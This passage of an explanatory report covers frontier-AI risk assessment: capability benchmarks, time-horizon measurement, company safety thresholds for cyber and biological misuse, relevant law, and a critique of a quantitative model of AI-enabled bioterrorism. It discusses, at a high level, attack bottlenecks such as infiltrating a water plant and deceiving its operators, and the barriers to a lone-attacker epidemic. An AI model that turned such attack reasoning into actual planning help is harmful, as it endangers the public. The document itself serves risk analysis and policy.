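In cybersecurity, the early part of that range was right. Many of the 2024 tests were capture-the-flag challenges, and models now solve nearly all the problems in comparable public sets, as Muse Spark 1.1 did on Cybench. On self-proliferation, the UK institute's trends report found that success on its own simplified self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. That is fast progress, but passing these tests falls short of spreading on the open internet against resistance. The forecasts for persuasion and self-reasoning are harder to check because later researchers have used different tests.

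The record so far is biased towards finding forecasters too cautious, because a forecast of 2029 can already be shown to be too late but not yet too early. The questions were also about test scores, so a forecaster could have named the right year for every test and still have known nothing about when, or whether, anyone would be hurt.

### Why projection is fragile

A test stops measuring progress once models can answer nearly all of its questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A better model could score hardly any higher, so a plot of these results would show progress stopping even if models kept improving.

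METR's measure has no maximum score, but it has a similar problem. The task set METR used from January had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. With so few long tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

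The November update extends the range, but most of its human completion times are estimates. This is hard to avoid because timing a person on a 2,000-hour task would take a working year, and at the current pace models' horizons would be ten times longer by then.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid doubling may partly reflect models passing through this easier range.

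A larger dispute concerns tasks that do not resemble real work. Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks with automatic rewards, which may be why models have improved at them so quickly. In the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal still reports some progress on evaluation design, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below".

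In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models' time horizon on staff tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that the chart badly misleads people about AI's current abilities and how fast they will grow.

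The gap is probably real, since OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Its size is much less certain, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible or badly explained, no model could reach an 80% success rate at any length.

The gap also matters more for some harms than for others. An attacker writing an exploit has a checkable goal, because the program either takes control of the machine or fails. Running a long covert operation against people who respond requires the kind of judgement that models still lack. Benchmark trends are therefore most informative about the cyber steps that most resemble benchmark tasks.

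Developers also disagree about whether to measure tasks at all. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next word or part of a word. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Measuring perplexity doesn't require timing humans on tasks, and it can keep falling after a model has passed every exam.

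Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

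Kaplan's first objection rules out perplexity as a measure for threat modelling, whatever its merits for an agreement between companies. An analyst cannot tell from a fall in perplexity from 8 to 7 whether the model has learned more virology, network security or French. Time horizons have a milder form of the same defect. A 40-hour horizon describes the size of a project, but the analyst still needs a separate argument about which projects could hurt people.

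### From capability to harm

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft into a procedure for making that argument. Their main criticism is that developers currently test for a few familiar dangers and overlook the rest. They add that tests can only establish a lower limit on what a model can do, since a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

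The assessor first lists "aspects" of the AI system, including its capabilities (such as writing exploits), its domain knowledge (such as how water-treatment plants work), and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do (such as running code or using the internet). The assessor then traces pathways from these aspects through the system's immediate environment and out into society. For example, a criminal might direct the model at a water utility's network, the model might reach the equipment that controls disinfection, and people might drink contaminated water before anyone noticed.

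*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a simpler chain of hazard, event and consequence. In one case, the hazard is a model with the capabilities needed for a biological or chemical weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard because it may or may not lead to harm.

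For a misuse pathway, the likelihood of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model can carry out the water attack, a 5% chance that somebody will try it within a year if the model can, and a 1% chance that an attempt will cause serious harm. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or a 1 in 2,500 chance of serious harm each year. If that harm would be 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is four deaths a year.

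Capability trends mainly inform the first factor. If the assessor had put it at 20% a year earlier, the rise to 80% would make the estimated risk four times larger. The first factor can then grow by only another quarter, to 100%, and any increase in risk beyond that must come from more people making the attempt or from attempts succeeding more often. A test score does not show how many people will try or how often they will succeed, although researchers have tried to derive the success rates of individual attack steps from benchmarks.

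Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose broad bands rather than exact figures, for instance one band for each power of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The bands make it clear how large the uncertainty is. If the three factors lie between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01, their product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected toll in the example would then range from one death in a century to ten deaths a year. An assessor can still use an estimate that wide to help rank dangers, provided the same person judged them in the same way, but cannot use it to show that a model meets a fixed safety standard.

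Murray and colleagues object that listing hazards this way produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Simple arithmetic can test this. Choosing one each from 20 capabilities, 15 fields of knowledge and ten affordances gives 3,000 combinations, and an analyst who spent an hour on each would need 75 working weeks. Capabilities can also be dangerous in pairs, and allowing two at a time raises the number to 28,500 and the work to about 14 years. Even on the slowest of METR's trends, the list of capabilities would by then have been out of date for over a decade.

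The objection is correct about a complete list, but Wisakanto and colleagues do not require one. Assessors sample the possibilities, prioritise the pathways with the most severe outcomes, and work both from aspects of the system to harms and from harms back to aspects. Chin keeps the work manageable in a cruder way, by fixing six types of catastrophe in advance, including three because developers already test for them. Both solutions bring back some of the top-down reasoning that a list of capabilities was supposed to supplement. For example, an analyst can rank 3,000 combinations by their worst plausible outcome and study only the first thirty, but the ranking requires knowledge of how water plants fail or how epidemics spread.

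## How expert workshops inform cyber and biology thresholds

Neither AI researchers nor domain specialists can write a reliable threat scenario alone. AI researchers seldom know how water plants fail or how epidemics spread, so they may assume that a step is hard because it looks technical. Plant engineers and virologists have that knowledge, but they may judge AI by a chatbot they tried a year ago, and the length of the tasks that models can finish has grown about tenfold since then. They may also assume that a step will stay hard because it always has been.

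### What a workshop has to settle

Suppose an AI researcher, a network security specialist and an engineer from a treatment plant meet to discuss the attack on a water utility described earlier. In this invented example, they have four things to settle:

- Who is attacking. A gang that wants a ransom and a state that wants casualties have different skills, budgets and patience.
- What the attacker has to do. The security specialist can list the steps for getting into the network, and the engineer can list those for interfering with disinfection.
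- Which step is the bottleneck. The AI researcher might expect it to be the break-in. The engineer might reply that staff also test the water by hand, so the hardest step is keeping them from noticing.
- What a test would have to show. If the engineer is right, a high score on break-in challenges is weak evidence of danger. Testers would need a realistic copy of the plant, and would have to find that attackers deceive its operators more often with the model than without it.

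Biology needs the same mix of knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that information alone may not get an attacker past practical barriers, such as access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. It also matches types of test to the questions they can answer. Benchmarks and laboratory tasks can show whether a model can do biological research by itself, and biosafety experts can probe whether its ideas for weapons are plausible. To learn whether a model helps non-experts fix failed procedures, testers need an uplift study, which compares people with and without the model.

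The Forum based this brief and its 2026 cyber report on what it calls "expert discussions", which may not have followed the steps above. For the biosafety brief, it says that participants came from academia, industry and government, but does not give their names or number, the questions they answered, or where they disagreed. For the cyber report, it credits discussions among its member firms.

This makes it hard to judge how much weight the consensus deserves. The member firms had already published frameworks with similar thresholds, so their agreement may partly reflect existing company policy. Collecting separate estimates from each expert, as in formal elicitation, would make that influence easier to detect.

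### Seven components of a cyber threat model

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report lists seven components of threat modelling. Its descriptions make them fairly easy to sort by starting point, though the report does not do this itself.

| Component | What analysts do | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply established security frameworks | Set out the kill chain, with help from catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, which covers attackers' tactics and techniques | Neither |
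| 2. State assumptions | Record the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and which attackers and weaknesses are in scope | Neither |
| 3. Identify threat scenarios | Begin with the worst outcomes and write a detailed path to each | Outcomes |
| 4. Project how models could lead to harm | Find the stages where an attacker would need AI help or gain a large advantage from it | Capabilities |
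| 5. Map contributing factors | Use data on real attacks and common software weaknesses to see where AI could save attackers labour or money | Neither |
| 6. Match threat models to tests | Link the feasibility of each threat to a model's test results | Both |
| 7. Keep updating | Revise the model after new incidents, research or test results | Both |

The order of the components puts outcomes before capabilities. The Forum's 2025 report on risk taxonomy let analysts start from either, but here the Forum says they typically begin with the most severe outcomes. Capabilities enter at the fourth component, mainly to show where AI would help with an existing scenario. A surprising new ability that fits none of the scenarios might not receive attention until the seventh component.

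Developers most need both kinds of expert for the sixth component, yet the Forum only asks companies to "consider" it. The Forum's example of a relevant test is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Repairing a program differs from breaking into one, so someone who understands attacks has to explain what a score implies about them.

### The two thresholds on which companies converged

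The first threshold concerns help to non-experts. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum asks whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. In cybersecurity, the question is whether it can significantly enable people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks.

The second threshold applies only to cybersecurity. A model reaches it by carrying out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The Frontier Model Forum singles this out because such a system could attack many targets at once, around the clock, whereas human attackers have limited time and skill.

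For both domains, the Forum lists tasks that would be strong signs that a model has reached a threshold if it performs them significantly better than existing resources:

| Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Generating or assessing ideas for biological threats | Planning an attack |
| Helping to acquire materials and equipment | Discovering a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that defenders do not yet know about |
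| Helping to design and formulate a weapon | Developing complex malware |
| Helping to release a weapon | Gaining higher access rights or moving through a network |
| Carrying out biological research autonomously | Attacking a well-defended target autonomously |

No single result is conclusive, and the Forum says it remains unclear which combination of evidence would be. In biology, the Forum treats a model crossing the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, because an attacker with such a model may still lack a laboratory.

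The Forum acknowledges that, with their focus on novices, cyber frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the greatest harm. It also leaves open how to compare a little help for many people with a lot of help for one group. Suppose a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.5% for each of 1,000 novices, and from 20% to 40% for one expert team. If each tries once, the model adds an average of four successful attacks by novices and 0.2 by experts. But if an expert attack does 100 times as much damage, helping the experts adds five times as much harm as helping the novices.

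The autonomy threshold may also come too late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, criticizes OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold for referring to "automating" attacks, because AI could massively boost human attackers before it automates anything.

The consensus has already shifted. The Forum's table of cyber thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, includes one from Anthropic, but the threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no row for cyberattacks. Its rows cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework.

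### What "significant" leaves undecided

Three companies' current thresholds for AI help with chemical or biological weapons look alike at first. The table draws on Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Who gets help | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
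| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The companies' thresholds also differ in how they define the attacker and what they measure. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker's knowledge, while Google describes resources, so a rich beginner or a poor expert could be covered by one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's threshold requires only that the novice can create the threat, whereas Anthropic's includes deploying it. Google looks at expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. A laboratory trial with novices would provide direct evidence about OpenAI's threshold, but only part of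 the evidence Google needs.

None of the three gives a figure for the amount of help. In the example above, the novices' chance of success rose fivefold but by only 0.4 percentage points, while the experts' chance doubled and rose by 20 points. A company that required at least a threefold increase would count only the novices' gain as significant, while one that required at least ten percentage points would count only the experts'. Both are reasonable readings of "significant", and the Forum suggests that companies agree on one.

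Even detailed thresholds still require interpretation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real world critical systems" without human intervention. The company has to decide how many systems count as "many". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

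### Fixed baselines, marginal risk and "risk creep"

Whether help is significant also depends on the baseline. A company can compare it with a fixed historical baseline or measure marginal risk by comparing it with whatever is available now.

The main objection to marginal risk is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases, none of them alarming alone, add up to a large one. In a hypothetical example, an attack has a 1% chance of success before any AI model is available, and each new model raises that chance by 20% over the best existing one. If every company has promised to add safeguards when its model raises the chance by at least 25%, no model reaches that threshold, even though the chance keeps rising.

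| Model | Chance of success | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 1.44% | 20% | 44% |
| Fifth | 2.49% | 20% | 149% |
| Tenth | 6.19% | 20% | 519% |

If the companies measure marginal risk, none of the ten models needs safeguards, although the attack has become six times as likely to succeed. With the fixed baseline, every model from the second onwards needs them.

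A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. If an eleventh company builds a model that only matches the tenth company's, and attackers can already use the tenth's freely, safeguards on the new model cost its developer money without stopping any attackers. The Forum also worries that companies could not keep to a fixed baseline if rivals ignored it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The case for the eleventh company depends on whether attackers can use the earlier models. If safeguards keep attackers out of all ten, an unguarded eleventh raises attackers' chance of success from 1% to 6.19%. A fair measure of marginal risk therefore has to include rivals' safeguards as well as their models' abilities. Google does this when it asks whether another public model has reached the same capability level with less effective protection.

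In practice, companies mix the two approaches. They tend to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and allow arguments about marginal risk when deciding which safeguards are enough. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to 2021 tools. Google uses a baseline without generative AI, much as Meta now does. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

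The companies attach conditions to arguments based on marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, but it must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must approve any risk report in which marginal risk plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to say when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small. These conditions make risk creep more visible but would not necessarily stop it, because each company in the example could truthfully report that it had added only a fifth.

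### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, carry out risk modelling that builds on those scenarios, and define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the Code's requirement that these tiers be measurable and that at least one lie beyond what the model has reached. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these providers were due to begin in August 2026.

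California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law does not set the thresholds itself, developers may be able to lower their risk of penalties by keeping their thresholds vague.

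OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. The framework describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but the second tier begins when a model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which is no easier to measure than "significant" help.

The new rules also cover smaller disasters. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count only under the first definition. Analysts who started from the higher threshold would therefore need to add smaller scenarios to satisfy the law.

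### How company frameworks scored on risk identification

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher did the initial scoring for risk identification, and two others checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

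The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI had the highest, at 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver shared the lowest, at 7%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 47%.

| Part of risk identification | What the assessors found |
|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | Most companies covered two to four domains, but few explained why they left others out |
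| Finding unknown risks | Every company scored between 0% and 10% |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%; the rest scored between 4% and 29% |

Meta earned its score by publishing threat scenarios for its catastrophic outcomes, and xAI earned its score by listing five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company published likelihood or severity scores for its risk models. OpenAI has since written that it estimates the probability and severity of harm in three domains, including cyberattacks, but its risk tiers don't include these estimates.

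These scores rate documents, so a company does badly if it models threats carefully but keeps the results secret, and can do well even if it breaks the detailed promises it makes. The assessors also checked whether a process was present, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall, though its 17% for risk identification was close to the median. Anthropic, Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since the assessment.

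The scores for unknown risks are the hardest to dispute, because seeing that a document omits a subject takes little judgement. In its 2026 framework, Google does promise to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains, but it gives few details about how.

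## A model that turns a laboratory skill into epidemic risk

Company frameworks seldom put numbers on likelihood or severity, but *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Righetti (2025) of the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, estimates both for one biological scenario. Righetti's model starts from an epidemic caused by a lone attacker and connects it to abilities that a trial could measure. Suppose AI raised the share of science graduates who could complete a benchmark laboratory task by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

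### From a broad fear to a testable threshold

Righetti defines a lone attacker as one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. These definitions exclude state weapons programmes, larger groups, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. The results are therefore closer to a lower limit on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

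Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill more than 100,000 people. Lone attackers are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances more than those of a state with its own weapons scientists.

Such an attacker faces three barriers, and Righetti sets an AI threshold for each:

- Making the virus. AI crosses this threshold if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who complete the benchmark task within three months by ten percentage points.
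- Planning the attack, including getting materials and avoiding detection. AI crosses this threshold if graduates who use it write plans that judges appointed by the US national security community score at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.
- Finding a virus that could cause an epidemic. AI crosses this threshold if most of a similar panel thinks that a design from a secure test would probably compare to COVID-19.

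Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single barrier stops every attempt, and that removing one would not guarantee success. The main scenario therefore combines the thresholds for making and planning.

The laboratory threshold is much more definite than company frameworks' references to "significant" help. Righetti specifies 100 graduates, a control group limited to the internet and the AI models of 2023, and a treatment group using the best current models with their refusals removed. But the trial is small. If the graduates split evenly and the result just met the threshold, about one person in the control group would succeed and six in the treatment group. If AI made no difference, chance would still divide seven successes that unevenly about one time in nine, so Righetti's additional assumption that a second team can replicate the finding is important.

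### Six numbers multiplied together

The model multiplies six parameters to get expected deaths per year:

deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The table gives Righetti's central values for science graduates, meaning people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Parameter | Meaning | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Graduates worldwide who could afford an attempt | 20 million | 20 million |
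| L | Share who could complete the laboratory task | 1% | 11% |
| O | Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 26% | 26% |
| R | People who would begin a serious attempt, per million per year | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| E | Chance that a released virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| D | Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

For today's graduates, A × L × O is 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26, or 52,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.03 attacks per million people a year, they would make 0.00156 attacks a year. A fifth of those would cause epidemics, or about one epidemic every 3,200 years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the average is 780 deaths a year.

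With AI, the same steps give 572,000 capable people, one epidemic about every 146 years and 17,160 deaths a year. The risk from graduates rises 22-fold because L grows 11-fold and R doubles.

The model keeps these values the same when AI crosses the planning threshold. People who can do the laboratory work today tend to be unusually capable, so they would also handle everything else better. AI would bring in less capable people, and Righetti assumes that its help with planning roughly makes up for their weaker skills. The 26% for O is avoidably uncertain, because Righetti's summary table gives 33% and the prose gives 50%. The tables also label this row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the model uses it as the share who succeed.

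Righetti repeats the calculation for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and for everyone else who could afford an attempt.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory task | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
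| Annual chance of an epidemic, from multiplying the central values | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk today. With AI, graduates account for about 60%, mainly because there are so many of them.

### Why the published figures differ from the product

Adding the three groups gives an annual chance of 0.16% today and 1.13% with AI, close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. Multiplying 0.16% and 1.13% by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths a year, roughly twice the published 2,000 and 14,000.

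The discrepancy comes from how Righetti handles uncertainty. Righetti gives each parameter a range as well as a central value, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 trials. Each trial draws a random value for each parameter, with likelier values drawn more often, and multiplies the values together. When the results are ranked, the median is the middle one, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

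Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that it is symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies the number by ten. Half the simulated epidemics therefore kill fewer than one million people, the midpoint on that scale, but a few very large ones raise the average to about 2.7 million. The table's 2.5 million is close to that average, while the published results are medians. Replacing the 2.5 million with one million gives about 1,600 and 11,300 deaths a year, much nearer to Righetti's figures.

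Righetti's headline estimate is that AI would add 12,000 deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. This estimate compares medians, but "expected deaths" normally means the average over all possibilities, including rare disasters. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, Righetti's ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with AI. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year, valued at more than $400 billion at the same $8.75 million each.

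### The evidence behind the numbers

Righetti rates the evidence as strongest for A, which is estimated from counts of US degrees scaled up to a global figure, and for D, which is estimated from records of natural epidemics.

The evidence for L is much weaker. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could succeed. In an earlier study, a panel of 12 experts put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. Righetti also looked at error rates in surgery and gliding as a rough check. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) think it is hard in general to measure uplift or set a credible baseline, because biological data are variable and much laboratory skill comes from practice rather than reading.

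Righetti's estimate of a 1% chance of success for graduates depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti expects 32% of those who put in a month of effort to last at least three months, 16% at least six months and 8% at least a year. In a larger forecasting survey, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Weighting each chance by the share of people who get that far and no further gives 0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7%, or about 1%.

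The same figures show a weakness in how the model uses the trial. Trial participants have a financial reason to keep going for three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers would persist that long. If AI added ten percentage points for those who did and nothing for the rest, L would rise by about three points, whereas Righetti raises it by ten. AI might also encourage people to persist, or give more help to those who try for longer, but Righetti models neither effect.

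Righetti bases a starting estimate of O on success rates in reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents succeeded. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. The resulting estimates of O range from 6% to 78%, depending on the reference class.

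The 20% figure for E relies heavily on private conversations with experts. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot check it.

### How often anyone would try

The result depends heavily on R. For graduates, its 90% range is 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100. Righetti attributes the wide range of the final estimates mainly to uncertainty about R for biologists with doctorates and about the size of the largest epidemics.

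There are few historical cases to work from, and nobody has yet caused an epidemic on purpose. Most biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019 involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and they killed nine people in total. Five of them died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, in which the suspect was a US anthrax researcher.

The researcher Rose Hadshar therefore reviewed past groups for Righetti and asked which of them might have chosen an epidemic weapon if biology had made it feasible. Hadshar found six possible cases and one strong one, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before turning to sarin gas. The cult was too large to count as a lone attacker. Such judgements depend on guesses about motive, and public records omit plots that police foiled quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the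 US who intend to use ricin each year is more than 30 times the public figure.

Righetti also compares epidemic terrorism with other violence, but the report gives two conflicting rates for plots against US presidents. The main text gives about 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, while an appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix is right, since 32 plots in nearly 80 years among an average of 175 million adults is about one per 430 million person-years. In the appendix, Righetti then settles on an overall rate for epidemic terrorism of one person in a billion per year, a thirtieth of the rate the model uses for graduates.

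Suppose the appendix rate applies to graduates and others, doubling with AI as before, while the rate for biologists with doctorates stays the same. The annual chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.12% to 0.28%, slightly more than double instead of sevenfold. The model's rates also imply that two or three people worldwide begin a serious attempt each year. The weapons database has only 13 cases of anyone pursuing a non-toxin biological agent between 1993 and 2024. Unrecorded plots could explain the gap, but the best evidence on them is probably in government files.

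The doubling of R is also an assumption. Righetti reasons that more people would try if they expected to succeed. This is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skill could confirm it. Without the doubling, the central values give an annual chance of 0.68% with AI instead of 1.13%, so the doubling accounts for almost half of the increase.

In Righetti's tests, the two parameters interact strongly. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the graduates' L is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their R is raised to one per million, but it exceeds 100,000 if both are raised.

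### What the reviewers estimated

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it, and paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. The reviewers gave a range for each parameter, saw what the model implied, and then made an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. They could also revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

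| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Deaths a year today | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Deaths a year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

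Righetti describes the medians as similar, and they are, compared with the width of the ranges. The estimates differ more on how many deaths AI adds, which matters most for a decision about safeguards. That number is 12,000 a year for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the specialists. Subtracting one group median from another is a crude measure, but it suggests that the specialists expected AI to add less risk than the headline comparison implies.

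The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Their comments show more disagreement than their medians do. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite. One could not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought its effect might be stronger than others believed. Three considered or mentioned raising R in the AI scenario, and one of them decided any increase would be too speculative.

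Righetti also asked about a scenario in which AI helps find a virus too. In that scenario, Righetti's estimate rises to 1.3% and 52,000 deaths a year, and the specialists' estimate rises to 0.8% and 68,000. None of these figures accounts for safeguards.

### Whether to put numbers on terrorism at all

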